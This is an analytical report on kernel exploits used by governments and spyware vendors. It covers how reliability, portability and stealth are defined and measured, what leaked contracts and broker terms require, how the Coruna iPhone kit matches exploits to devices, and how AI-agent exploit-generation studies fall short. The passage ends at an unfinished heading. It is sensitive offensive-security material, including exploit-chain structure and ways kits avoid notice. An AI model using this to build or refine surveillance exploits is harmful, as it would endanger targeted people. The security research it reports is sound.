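# Reliability, stealth and portability in state and spyware-vendor kernel exploits, and whether AI evaluations measure them

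## What are reliability, stealth and portability in a kernel exploit?

A kernel exploit is a program that uses a flaw in the kernel, the core of an operating system, to gain powers its user should not have. Governments use kernel exploits to break into the phones of people they want to watch. Many buy spyware from commercial surveillance vendors, often with the exploits that install it. Security researchers write kernel exploits to prove that a flaw is serious or to collect a bug bounty, and AI agents now write them too. These exploits all give much the same control of the machine, but they differ in how often they work (reliability), how many devices they work on (portability), and how much the owner or an investigator can notice (stealth).

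### The kernel and its place in an attack on a phone

The kernel runs with the highest privileges on the device. It allocates memory and processor time, operates the hardware, and keeps programs apart, so that a game cannot read the messages in a chat app. Whoever controls the kernel can remove that separation and then read the messages, switch on the microphone or install spyware. The kernel is also very large, so flaws can go unnoticed. *Kernel Security in the Wild* (Maar, 2025) reports that the Linux kernel, which Android uses, had about 40 million lines of code in January 2025, and cites research in which kernel flaws lasted five years on average before they were fixed.

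A remote attacker usually cannot start by attacking the kernel. Phone apps run inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions that lets each app reach only a small part of the kernel. Attackers therefore use an exploit chain, several exploits run in sequence. In Maar's description of the Android case, the attacker first exploits a flaw in software that takes in outside data, such as a browser or a messaging app, to run code inside the sandbox. The attacker then either attacks the kernel directly or first takes over a more privileged service that can reach more of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit kit with 23 exploits in five full chains. *Google uncovers Coruna iOS Exploit Kit targeting iOS 13–17.2.1* (Paganini, 2026) reproduces part of Google's component list, with separate entries for reading and writing memory inside the browser's web-content process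 and for bypassing pointer authentication, a hardware check on the addresses a program uses.

The flaw an exploit uses may be a zero-day, which the software's maker does not know about, or an N-day, which is public but not yet patched everywhere. N-days can stay useful for a long time. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tracked fixes from the public Linux source code to Google's Pixel phones and found a median delay of 181 days for the eight that had arrived.

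Most Linux kernel exploits begin with memory corruption, in which a bug lets a program change memory it has no right to change, for instance by writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after the kernel has freed it. This alone often gives the attacker very little, perhaps a few bytes at an awkward position. The attacker has to turn it into an exploit primitive, a single controlled ability such as reading or writing a chosen memory address, and then use weak primitives to gain stronger ones. Shehada and Qian had an AI agent write exploits for known Android kernel flaws. Of the 17 that worked, ten could write any value to any address, and the other seven used weaker primitives.

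Writing to the wrong address can cause a kernel panic, a crash of the whole operating system that restarts the device and usually leaves a log. Two things make the right address hard to know. First, kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) places the kernel at a different memory address at each start, so many exploits must first find out where it is. Second, positions inside the kernel change from build to build. A build is one exact compiled version of an operating system for one device or configuration. *Exploit Engineering*, a talk by Halbronn, Plaskett and Adams, exploit developers at the security firm NCC Group, shows their testing tool finding 30 builds of one kernel version in a single release of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution for ordinary computers.

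### Definitions that allow measurement

Exploit reliability is the share of runs in which one finished exploit succeeds on a given target. *Playing for K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with earlier academic work, which accepted an exploit with any chance of success, even one in a hundred. The same exploit can do well on an idle machine and badly on a busy one. *Take a Step Further* (2024), a study of one family of Linux exploitation techniques, notes that people who break into their own phones to remove the maker's restrictions can minimize the workload. It predicts that success rates will fall on a machine under extreme load. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without the device, build and workload.

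Shehada and Qian's procedure is a usable way to measure reliability. They ran each exploit ten times, every time on a freshly started virtual phone. They counted a run as a success only if the app gained full administrative rights and read a protected secret, and the kernel did not crash. But ten runs per exploit is a small sample. An exploit that works 75% of the time would still pass all ten about one time in eighteen. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes around 300 runs without a failure.

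A success rate alone also leaves out what happens in the failed runs. Some failures leave the system running, so the attacker can try again, while others cause a kernel panic. In 2020, Azad wrote about an exploit he had built at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. One flaw he considered depended on a race, in which the attacker had to change a value in the short interval between two reads of it. He estimated that a simple attempt would succeed about 25% of the time. A failed attempt did no serious harm, so a program could keep trying until one succeeded.

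An exploit that fails on most single attempts can still be more reliable overall than one that usually succeeds, if its failures rarely cause a panic. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *p* the chance that it causes a panic, with clean failures making up the rest. If attempts are independent and the attacker retries after every clean failure, the exploit eventually succeeds with probability *s* / (*s* + *p*). With *s* at 25%, that probability is 100% if *p* is zero and 83% if *p* is 5%. An exploit that succeeds on the first attempt in 80% of cases and panics in the rest has an overall success rate of 80%.

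Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing systems by attacking them, requires each new module to be labelled separately for stability, reliability and side effects. Metasploit's *definition of module reliability side effects and stability* explains the labels. Stability covers crashes, reliability covers whether the module works every time, and side effects are the traces it leaves in logs, on disk or on the screen. Metasploit's exploit ranking, by contrast, combines crash risk, recognition of the target and success rate in a single scale. The lowest rank is for exploits that succeed in 15% of cases or fewer, and the highest is for exploits that never crash the service, which normally excludes exploits that corrupt memory.

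Portability is the range of devices and builds on which an exploit works. To measure it, an evaluator fixes a list of builds and counts those on which the exploit reaches a stated reliability. The choice of list matters because ten builds that most people's phones run are worth more to an attacker than a hundred that hardly anyone has installed. It also matters whether the exploit runs unchanged or somebody has to rework it first. Shehada and Qian's agent ported its exploits to other builds in all 34 cases they tried, but it revised the exploit each time. The median cost of porting was about $12 for a newer version on the same branch of the Android kernel and about $33 for a neighbouring branch. A tool with wide portability in the stricter sense of running unchanged would already include the adaptations and select the right one for each device.

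Stealth is the degree to which an attack goes unnoticed by the target and leaves little evidence for investigators. It has no natural unit because it depends on who is looking and what they can examine. A phone's owner can notice a restart or something odd on the screen, while an investigator with a copy of the phone's data can find log entries, leftover files and changed settings. To measure stealth, an evaluation would have to specify the observer and the data they have, then calculate the share of runs after which they find something. Shehada and Qian's evaluator didn't measure this. It even required each exploit to stop SELinux, Android's system of access rules, from enforcing anything, a change that anyone examining the running phone can see.

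A kernel panic counts against both the reliability and the stealth of an exploit. Maar writes that a crash "breaks stealth" and may set off a forensic investigation.

### One exploit in three situations

A hypothetical exploit targets a flaw in networking code that Linux servers and Android phones share. It succeeds in 90% of runs and causes a kernel panic in the other 10%, counting retries after clean failures as part of the same run. (The median success rate for Shehada and Qian's 17 exploits was also 90%.) Its developer tries it at home, then submits it for a bounty, and then a government wants to use it on somebody's phone.

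| Situation | Reliability | Portability | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test machine | One success is enough | One build, of the developer's choosing | Not tested |
| Bounty server | Must work within the attempts the rules allow | One build, known in advance | Not tested |
| Unknown person's phone | The first run may be the only one | Whatever build the person has | Tested by the owner, and perhaps later by an investigator |

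An exploit is easier to get working on a test machine, where nothing else is running, a debugger shows the contents of kernel memory, and a panic means only a minute's wait. Plenty of published work reasonably stops at about this stage. Azad ended his project once he could read and write kernel memory on one phone model, the Samsung Galaxy S10. He had learned what he set out to learn, although "the system was not yet stable".

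Results from a test machine can also be misleading. Halbronn and colleagues traced the failure of one step in their exploit partly to a stray debugging message and the way a virtual machine's graphics driver handled it. They found the problem because one of them happened to use that virtual machine software. Shehada and Qian gave their agent administrative access to a development machine but judged its exploits on a separate one that the agent could not inspect. Most of the attempts that ran out of money had already produced partial results, but stalled while the agent was trying to make the exploit work without help available only on the development machine. In one case, a program gained full control when the agent launched it from a developer's command line but failed after the agent repackaged it as an ordinary app, because repackaging changed the layout of memory.

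On a bounty server, the exploit has to work without a debugger. In a programme such as Google's kernelCTF, the entrant proves success by reading a secret called a flag. The entrant knows the build beforehand and can rehearse on a copy. If the server restarts after a panic and allows another run, a 90% success rate is ample, because two runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. Crashes are acceptable, and the organisers want to see how the attack works.

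On the phone, each additional requirement lowers the chance of success. Suppose the earlier stages of the chain work 90% of the time, the exploit supports 60% of the builds that likely targets use, and the kernel stage works 90% of the time on those builds. The chance of taking over a phone picked from that group is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 49%. The unsupported 40% of builds need not cause panics, since an operator who can identify the build beforehand can choose not to run the exploit. The kernel stage's 10% panic rate is harder to avoid. If that stage runs on 20 phones, the chance of at least one panic is 88%, compared with 18% at a panic rate of 1%. The difference between 90% and 99% reliability is therefore very large for someone who plans to use the same exploit many times, though a bounty entrant would hardly notice it.

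### Productisation and agent consistency

Productisation is the engineering that turns an exploit shown to work once into a dependable tool for many targets. Vendors do this work in private, but Halbronn and colleagues give an outside view of it. They conclude in their slides that "there's a lot more to exploit writing than just PoCs". A PoC, or proof of concept, is the program that first shows a flaw is usable. They report reducing the crash rate of one Linux exploit to about 0%, but do not say how many times they ran it. Because memory-corruption exploits are hard to make portable and testing by hand is slow, they also built a system that sets up many target machines, runs the exploit on each and records the result.

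Agent consistency is the share of attempts in which an AI agent, given the same flaw and starting from scratch each time, produces a working exploit. It differs from exploit reliability, which is how often a single finished exploit works when run repeatedly on fresh machines.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) shows how much an agent's results can vary between attempts, though it tested triggering known Linux kernel bugs, which is easier than exploiting them. With identical settings, the same system succeeded on 56 of 100 bugs in one run and 52 in the next. The totals were similar, but the system triggered only 45 bugs in both runs and 63 in at least one. Further repeats added one more bug to those 63.

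Shehada and Qian measured both how often their agent produced an exploit and how often those exploits worked. The agent produced verified exploits for 17 of 38 flaws, or 45%, and those exploits had a median reliability of 90%. The 45% is a success rate across different flaws and doesn't measure the agent's consistency, because the agent had only one full attempt at each. Some of the 21 failures may have been bad luck, and they say that repeating the experiment might give different results. The 17 exploits also varied in reliability. One worked in only one of its ten runs, so it was nearly useless as a tool even though it counted as a success for the agent. Conversely, an agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts might produce an exploit that hardly ever fails.

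*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) has a category for attempts in which the agent crashes the kernel but never gains the required primitive. This category is useful for seeing where agents get stuck, but it doesn't measure how often a finished exploit would panic a phone.

The two rates also count failures that have different consequences for an attacker. Shehada and Qian spent $1,692 in model fees per verified exploit, including the failed attempts. An attacker could make those attempts in private, keep the best program and delete the rest. But a finished exploit fails on the target's phone, where the owner may see the restart and the log may survive.

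## What do government buyers and exploit brokers ask for?

Governments rarely publish what they require of an exploit. The evidence comes mostly from leaked sales proposals, stolen company emails and a lawsuit, so more of it records what sellers offered than what buyers asked for. It also seldom mentions the kernel. A government that buys spyware normally buys a complete system and may never see the kernel exploit inside it. Outsiders infer most of what they know about the required reliability, portability and stealth from the terms for the whole product.

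### Intellexa's proposals

Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) describes an offer, leaked in 2022, in which Intellexa, an alliance of spyware companies, priced a product called Nova at €8 million. The price covered an exploit chain that infects iPhones and Android phones once the target opens a link, the spyware itself, a system for analysing the collected data, installation and training. The customer could run the spyware on ten phones at a time and make 100 successful infections in total. The phones had to be in the customer's country and use SIM cards from that country, though another €1.2 million would add SIM cards from five more countries. If a software maker patched a zero-day in the chain during the first year, Intellexa would supply a new exploit.

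The leaked Nova pages contain only a partial list of supported Android devices, as SecurityWeek reported. Intellexa's *Predator Premium National System* (2021), an earlier proposal for much the same spyware, has a fuller list. Its appendix lists about 15 iPhones and more than 50 Samsung and Huawei phones, with the supported system versions for each. Intellexa promised to support Android 9 to 11, the latest version of iOS (then 14.3) and iOS versions from the previous 12 months. The €13.6 million price covered 20 phones at a time and 400 successful infections.

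This appendix is the most detailed statement of portability in any of the leaked offers, but it commits Intellexa to only limited support. A phone model and an Android version don't identify a build, since the maker issues many builds of the same version as it sends out security updates. None of the Samsung or Huawei entries includes Android 11, although the price table does. Intellexa also said it would be obliged to support a particular device or version only once it had obtained the capability, so a customer could have no way to infect a phone on the list. It would "productize" a listed device at a customer's request, subject to its own written approval, and capabilities could vary between devices.

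The payment schedule gave the buyer little leverage over performance. Half the price was due at the start and another 40% when the hardware arrived. Only the last 10%, or €1.36 million, depended on completing an acceptance test at the customer's site. Intellexa's proposal set no pass mark for this test, but it left the full technical details to a later contract, which might have set one. The price included a year of updates, bug fixes and technical support, and a second year would cost another 25% of the price, or €3.4 million.

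These were also only offers. Ukraine turned down a proposal from Intellexa, according to The New York Times.

### How a limit on infections affects reliability

Intellexa called its allowance of infections a "magazine", and only successful infections counted against it. In the 2021 proposal, 100 additional infections cost €900,000. Amnesty International's *Predator Files* (2023) infers a minimum cost of €9,000 per successful infection from this price. Including the base price, the average cost is €34,000 for each of the 400 infections in the 2021 proposal and €80,000 for each of Nova's 100.

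Failed attempts don't use up the magazine, so the customer doesn't pay for them directly. But this arrangement sets no minimum success rate. Intellexa could meet the same terms with a chain that works half the time, which needs about 800 attempts to make 400 infections, or one that works 90% of the time, which needs about 444. The magazine is also a maximum, and the customer isn't guaranteed to reach it. The customer pays in advance, and the proposal contains no refund for infections that never happen.

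Both sides still have reasons to want fewer failures. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) points out that every link sent to a target risks exposing the operation, because a suspicious target may give the link to forensic experts. If their investigation leads to a patch, a vendor that has promised replacements must find another exploit, so it has a financial interest in reliability even where the contract doesn't specify a success rate.

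The effect is stronger when customers have to infect the same phone repeatedly. Spyware bought at the base price disappears when the phone restarts. Persistence, which lets it survive a restart, cost €2.4 million extra in the 2021 proposal and €3 million extra with Nova. Google found that many customers decline it and plan to reinfect the phone instead. Spyware that stays on a phone is easier to detect, so these customers gain stealth but depend more on reliability. If a phone restarts ten times during an operation and each reinfection has a 90% chance of working on the first attempt, the chance that all ten do is 35%. Raising the success rate of each reinfection to 99% raises that chance to 90%. Reinfections also count against the magazine, so a phone that restarts once a week would use 52 of Nova's 100 infections in a year.

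Promising a year of service similarly requires portability, because phones move to new builds whenever their makers release updates, and a vendor must keep adapting its exploits to maintain the coverage it sold. Intellexa limited this commitment too, warning that the effects of system updates on persistence might vary and leaving them to a separate service agreement.

### Testimony about NSO Group

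WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, provides evidence about a product that governments bought. NSO's vice president of global business operations, Sarit Bizinsky Gil, testified about prices for European governments between 2018 and 2020. The Jerusalem Post reported that the "standard price" was $7 million for hacking 15 devices at a time, and that the ability to hack phones abroad cost about $1 million or $2 million more. *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* mentions a charge of about $1 million for "covert vectors". Vectors are routes for delivering spyware to a phone, so NSO seems to have charged extra for at least some stealth.

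| | Predator (2021 proposal) | Nova (2022 leak) | Pegasus (European customers, 2018–2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base price | €13.6 million | €8 million | $7 million |
| Phones at one time | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Successful infections included | 400 | 100 | Unknown |
| Phones abroad | €3.5 million extra | €1.2 million extra for five countries | $1 million to $2 million extra |
| Surviving a restart | €2.4 million extra | €3 million extra | Unknown |
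| Response to patches | Updates and fixes for 12 months | New exploits for 12 months | Contract terms unknown |

NSO executives acknowledged that the financial value of Pegasus depended on installing it invisibly, with no click from the target (Swift, 2025, *WhatsApp lawyers press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware*). Such a zero-click attack leaves no suspicious link for the target to notice. It also removes a common cause of failure, since a wary target may never open a link. An unopened link can make an operation fail even if the kernel exploit is perfect, so a vendor's overall success rate can differ from the reliability of its kernel exploit.

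NSO's customers played a small part in an attack. According to Cyber Daily, NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that NSO and its system handled the installation through WhatsApp and that customers did not operate it. NSO also runs much of the infrastructure that delivers the attacks. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026), drawing on a deposition from the case, describes an NSO team that obtains servers and tries to keep them from being traced to the company or its customer. The customer asks for data from a phone and NSO has to work out how to get it, so the customer has little reason to specify how often the kernel stage must work.

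The lawsuit also shows how a vendor replaces an attack vector that stops working. WhatsApp disabled an NSO vector called Heaven in 2018 and another called Eden after detecting NSO's messages in May 2019. NSO then built a third, Erised, which it used until at least May 2020, according to a court filing described by CyberScoop. Customers paid up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to the WhatsApp vectors, The Record reported. A customer whose licence ran through the summer of 2019 would have needed the replacement. Neither report gives the contract terms that covered such a loss, or says whether NSO also had to change its kernel exploits. It may not have needed to, because a vendor can lose the first stage of a chain and keep using the later ones.

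Keeping such a service running is expensive. NSO's research and development unit, which finds flaws and develops exploits for them, spent $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024, according to *Seven things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*. Those totals don't separate the cost of developing new exploits from the cost of maintaining old ones.

### What exploit brokers require

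Brokers buy exploits from independent researchers and sell them to vendors or governments. Their terms come closer to specifying the exploit itself. Zerodium, for years one of the best-known brokers, offered up to $2.5 million per submission. The price depended partly on which versions and systems the exploit supported, how reliable it was and whether it allowed process continuation, meaning the attacked program keeps running afterwards. A program that closes unexpectedly can alert the user, so process continuation matters for stealth as well as reliability. Zerodium checked each submission within a week and sometimes paid in instalments.

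For a separate bounty on the Tor anonymity network's browser, Zerodium required an exploit to be "fully functional, reliable" and to get past all the relevant defences, according to IBTimes UK. It didn't say what success rate would count as reliable.

A researcher may not have to finish developing an exploit before selling it. Crowdfense, a broker that has offered up to $3 million for a full chain, says it tests and improves exploits before offering them to institutional customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Research Firm Offers $3 Million for iOS, Android 0-Days*. Crowdfense (2019) also said its $15 million programme would fund both the purchase and the "further refinement" of zero-days. A broker may therefore set a lower standard for researchers than its own customers expect.

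Newer buyers advertise much larger sums. Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* cites reports that a Russian broker and Advanced Security Solutions, a startup in the United Arab Emirates, have each offered up to $20 million. It describes actual payments and terms as opaque, so these offers are weak evidence of how dependable an exploit must be to earn the full amount.

Some customers pay for a continuing supply of exploits instead of a single one. A listing from Carahsoft, which resells technology to American public agencies, describes a subscription from the research company Exodus Intelligence. Exodus guarantees to maintain at least four capabilities throughout the year and continuously tests its exploits for reliability, code updates and product coverage. The service therefore covers reliability and portability, but the listing gives no numerical targets for either. The subscription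 also includes three kernel or baseband exploits a year, or one full chain. The baseband is the part of a phone that handles radio communication. Customers can also request a capability, but they bear the risk that the work falls short. Exodus will spend up to 200 hours on the request and deliver the results even if the exploit is incomplete.

### Hacking Team's purchases

The clearest record of how a spyware vendor bought exploits comes from Hacking Team, an Italian company whose emails leaked in 2015. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) uses the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with sellers. Most of the exploits attacked desktop software such as Adobe Flash, a now-defunct browser add-on, and were much cheaper than today's phone exploits. But the emails show the company negotiating over testing, supported versions and replacements.

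In October 2013, Hacking Team bought an exploit for $45,000 from Vitaliy Toropov, a freelance developer in Russia. It was the company's first purchase from him, and staff had three days to test whether the exploit worked reliably on the advertised targets. They were pleased that it ran quickly and let the attacked program keep running. In another negotiation, over a Windows exploit that could help an attacker escape a sandbox, the buyer would have had two weeks for testing, but the sale apparently never went through.

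Buyers usually spread payments over several months. For Toropov's first two exploits, Hacking Team paid about half up front and the rest over the next two months, as long as the flaw remained unpatched. This arrangement reduces the buyer's loss if the exploit quickly becomes useless. In April 2015 the company bought a third exploit from him for $39,000. Adobe patched the flaw within a month, and Toropov supplied a replacement for free.

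These warranties covered only a small part of an exploit's possible life. Adobe patched the flaw in Toropov's first exploit about 18 months after the sale. The second, which Hacking Team bought in January 2014, remained unknown to Adobe until the emails leaked in July 2015. Because one exploit lasted less than a month and two lasted about a year and a half, Hacking Team could not easily predict when it would need a replacement. It bought the third partly as a spare.

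Support for additional versions could cost extra. Hacking Team tested an Adobe Reader exploit and found that it failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1. The broker, Netragard, pointed out that the original specification didn't include Windows 8.1. The developer offered to add it for $30,000, and Hacking Team apparently declined. Hacking Team had agreed to pay $80,500 for the exploit, so the addition would have raised the price by 37%. It also complained that exploits from VUPEN, a French exploit company, worked only on old, uncommon or very specific configurations.

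In 2014, Hacking Team signed a consulting agreement with Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore who had a proof of concept for a Windows kernel exploit that gained higher privileges. To make it work from inside the Chrome and Internet Explorer sandboxes, he also needed to bypass KASLR, and a contact quoted him 20,000 Singapore dollars for a leak of kernel memory addresses that would let him do so. Ching had founded his company by August 2014 and was ready to deliver the exploit the following April, with support for 32-bit and 64-bit versions of Windows up to 8.1. Hacking Team paid him a bonus of 30,000 Singapore dollars, about $20,000, on top of his fee. The months between the proof of concept and delivery are a rough measure of how long one developer took to turn an exploit into a product, although he may also have been doing other work.

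The emails also mention Ching's role in the Singaporean army, which Tsyrklevich presumes was his compulsory service. He tested and fixed the zero-day exploits that the army bought, so at least one government expected some purchased exploits to need repair before use.

### Stated success rates

Only one of these records, Netragard's catalogue from April 2014, gives a numerical success rate. It lists a Flash exploit with a sandbox escape as about 80% reliable. The exploit worked on Windows XP and Windows 7, but not on Windows 8 or in Chrome. The 80% is the seller's figure, given without the number of test runs or an explanation of what happened in the other 20%. The listing shows that a broker thought an exploit with a stated failure rate of about one in five was worth offering to professional buyers, though it doesn't establish that anyone bought it.

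No proposal, broker's offer, email or testimony described here contains a success rate close to 100%, either as a requirement or as a measured result. Buyers may have demanded one in private. It would most likely appear in the final contracts and acceptance-test instructions, which are not among the leaked papers. Still, the commercial record does not directly support the common claim that vendors achieve near-perfect reliability. Words like "reliable" in an advertisement are weak evidence, and Amnesty International warns that marketing material often overstates how well surveillance products work.

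Vendors could know their real success rates. In a leaked Intellexa training video from 2023, described by Amnesty International, an instructor connects to a customer's live system and looks through its logs. The logs describe an apparently failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the phone's software versions and the stage the attack reached. With logs like these from all its customers, Intellexa could calculate how often its exploits worked on each software version and at which stage they usually failed.

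## How do spyware makers and states support many devices and builds?

A vendor can keep a collection of exploits, identify the target's phone and run the ones that fit it, so it doesn't need a single exploit that works on every phone. Researchers have recovered several such collections from real attacks. These are better evidence of portability than a sales proposal, because anyone with the code can check which devices and versions it supports. But a captured copy doesn't include a record of its failures, so it is worse evidence of reliability.

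### How Coruna matches exploits to a phone

The best-documented collection is Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that Google disclosed in March 2026. It targets iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). Google Threat Intelligence Group captured the first parts in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using them. At the end of that year, the group found the same kit on a large set of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, and collected a few hundred samples. In one case the operators had put a debug version online, which left the exploits and their internal names readable.

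An attack begins when an iPhone loads a web page containing Coruna. A script checks that the device is a real iPhone and identifies its model and iOS version. It then loads a matching exploit for WebKit, the software that displays web pages on iPhones, followed by a matching bypass for pointer authentication. The script stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people who expect targeted attacks, or if the user is browsing privately. Stopping in these cases probably helps the operators avoid notice.

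After the browser exploit has run, a second program downloads a list of packages and chooses among them. Some of the scam sites were still online when Google published its findings, so researchers at the security company Kaspersky could download and decrypt everything. According to Kaspersky's *Coruna: the framework used in Operation Triangulation* (2026), each package has a numerical label that encodes its type, the kind and generation of processor it needs, and the iOS version it supports. The program compares these labels with the phone and downloads the packages that match. The code also recognises a label for exploits against old iPhones with 32-bit processors, although the kit contains none. The developers may have stopped supporting those phones, or the scammers' copy may have been incomplete.

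Which exploit works can depend on a phone's processor as well as its iOS version. For iOS 16.4.0, Google lists one sandbox escape for phones with an A12 chip or older, and another for phones with A13 to A16 chips.

### Covering four years of iOS

Google's list groups the 23 exploits by function. Five gain control of memory inside the browser, five bypass pointer authentication and two escape the sandbox. Six attack the kernel to raise the attacker's privileges, though one of these only leaks information. The last five bypass the Page Protection Layer, which guards some especially sensitive memory even against an attacker who can already write to the rest of kernel memory.

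The five browser exploits cover the whole range in adjoining blocks: iOS 13 to 15.1.1, 15.2 to 15.5, 15.6 to 16.1.2, 16.2 to 16.5.1, and 16.6 to 17.2.1. Each block ends where Apple fixed the flaw. For example, Apple fixed the first flaw in iOS 15.2, where the second block starts. The first block lasted more than two years. The other four averaged about six months each, so a vendor that wanted to keep attacking up-to-date iPhones during those four would have needed a new browser flaw about twice a year. This is only an estimate, because the list gives the versions each exploit targets, not when it was written.

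The kernel exploits follow a different pattern, with some overlaps. The coverage below combines Google's version ranges for the two types and uses the developers' own code names.

| iOS versions | Browser exploit | Kernel exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 13.x | buffout | Neutron, with the information leak Dynamo |
| 14.0 to 14.4.x | buffout | Pendulum |
| 14.5 to 15.1.1 | buffout | Photon |
| 15.2 to 15.5 | jacurutu | Photon or Gruber |
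| 15.6 to 15.7.6 | bluebird | Photon or Gruber |
| 15.7.7 to 16.1.2 | bluebird | Gruber |
| 16.2 to 16.3.1 | terrorbird | Gruber |
| 16.4 to 16.5.1 | terrorbird | Parallax or Gruber |
| 16.6 to 16.7 | cassowary | Parallax or Gruber |
| 16.7.1 to 16.7.4, and 17.0 to 17.2.1 | cassowary | Gruber |

The version boundaries are approximate, because Kaspersky and Google give slightly different limits for some of the kernel exploits. Kaspersky describes the newest exploit as covering versions below 17.2, whereas Google includes 17.2.1.

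Coruna had spare kernel exploits for some older iOS versions but depended on a single one, Gruber, for the newest. If Apple had fixed Gruber's flaw on every iPhone at once, including phones with old versions of iOS, Coruna would have lost iOS 15.7.7 to 16.3.1 and everything after 16.7, including all of iOS 17. Fixing only Photon's flaw would have protected iOS 14.5 to 15.1.1, but Gruber would still have worked from 15.2 onwards. Fixing only the Parallax flaw would not have protected any version, because Gruber covers all of the same ones. Neither Google nor Kaspersky explains the overlaps. A second exploit might have been a reserve, or it might have worked better on certain chips.

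Fixing a browser flaw would have been more effective, because the kit had no backup for any of its browser exploits. Without cassowary, for instance, it could not have attacked any phone running iOS 16.6 or later, even though two kernel exploits covered parts of that range.

Real patches do much less than this, because they protect only the phones that install them. Apple closed the buffout flaw in iOS 15.2, but a phone still running 15.1.1 is as exposed as it was in 2021. This is why a vendor would keep exploits for software several years old.

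Apple fixed both the cassowary and Gruber flaws in iOS 17.3, which ended Coruna's coverage of new versions. But one of the Page Protection Layer bypasses still worked on 17.3, and another worked up to 17.4. Anyone with new browser and kernel exploits could have kept using these bypasses.

Interchangeable parts save developers a great deal of work. In the table, the five browser exploits and five main kernel exploits form 11 different pairs. One kernel exploit, Gruber, is paired with four of the browser exploits. If the developers had written every chain separately, they would have had to write and test a kernel exploit for each pair.

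### One code base for five kernel exploits

Kaspersky recognised one of the kernel exploits in Coruna as an updated version of one from Operation Triangulation, an espionage campaign the company had discovered after noticing suspicious traffic from iPhones on its office Wi-Fi. Kaspersky had reported the flaws to Apple, which fixed them during testing of iOS 16.5. Yet the Coruna exploit also checked for iOS 17.2 and for the A17 and M3 chips, all released later. Those checks were useless in this exploit because the flaw it relied on had already been fixed in those versions.

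All five kernel exploits come from the same source code and differ only in the flaws they use. The developers added the checks for their newer exploits, and the old one got them when somebody recompiled it. The developers had to add support for a new chip only once. Two of the five exploits date from after the discovery of Operation Triangulation, so when the developers lost those zero-days, they kept their framework and added exploits for new flaws.

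The later stages of the attack don't depend on a particular flaw either. Each kernel exploit leaves objects in the kernel that let other programs read and write kernel memory. The launcher, which starts the spyware, uses these objects instead of triggering the flaw again, so its developers could presumably keep it when a new kernel exploit replaced an old one.

Google found that the exploits contain extensive documentation and comments in native English, along with reusable modules for getting past common defences. These features help a team whose members must revise each other's exploits for years, though someone who attacks one phone model for a research article, as Azad did, has little need for them. Kaspersky concluded that the kit was designed as a whole rather than patched together from unrelated parts.

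### From a vendor's customer to criminals

Google saw three groups use Coruna in 2025. The surveillance company's customer used it in highly targeted operations. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group that Google calls UNC6353 hid it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of industrial suppliers and local shops. The group delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one geographical area. By the end of the year, a financially motivated group in China, UNC6691, was delivering it to anyone who opened its scam sites on a vulnerable iPhone.

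The criminals used Coruna to steal money. The program they installed looks for cryptocurrency wallets and searches the user's notes for phrases such as "bank account". Its log messages are in Chinese, but the comments in the exploits are in English, which suggests that different people wrote them. The exploits didn't need to be rewritten for the new purpose, and there is no sign that the original developers helped. Coruna was therefore portable in the stricter sense that it ran unchanged, even for people who hadn't built it. Google doesn't say how often the exploits worked.

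Coruna's origin is fairly clear, though not officially confirmed. Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence with surveillance tools*. Rocky Cole of the mobile security company iVerify, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), thinks the kit cost millions of dollars to develop and resembles other tools publicly attributed to the American government.

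How Coruna spread is still unclear. Google suspects an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. A theft from Trenchant is an obvious possibility, because its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling eight exploit components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). However, Uren's account does not connect the case to Coruna, which became public months after the plea.

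### Lookup tables in older iPhone chains

In 2019 Google's Project Zero published analyses of five iPhone exploit chains from an earlier campaign. The oldest, which Beer describes in *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 1*, had probably been in use since September 2016. It stored the kernel addresses and other values it needed in a table, and looked them up by the combination of the phone's hardware identifier and exact iOS build.

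The chain supported only iOS 10.0.1 to 10.1.1, about three months of releases, but this covered 59 combinations of device and build. It worked on eight iPhone models, from the 5s to the 7 Plus, and Apple sold some of these in several hardware variants, for a total of 11 identifiers. Seven of the identifiers had five supported builds each and the other four had six. The developers also had to handle differences that a list of addresses can't capture. iPhones with 1 GB of memory used smaller memory pages than newer models did, which changed how the kernel arranged its data, so the exploit had to check how much memory the phone had.

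Not every combination of device and build required new research. Beer prints the entries for two successive builds on one iPhone 5s variant, and their values are identical. A developer still had to obtain and check both builds, but could automate much of that repetitive work. Apple created a harder problem when it fixed the flaw in iOS 10.2. However, Beer found a closely related mistake in the same code that Apple didn't fix until iOS 12, so with minor changes the exploit could have kept working for years.

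The exploit's techniques date from around the time of iOS 10, so Beer concluded that the attackers had probably written each chain while the iOS versions it supported were current. They had therefore been able to attack a fully updated iPhone for at least two years. They used a succession of chains that each covered a narrow range of versions and had to work only until the next was ready.

### Why Android takes more work

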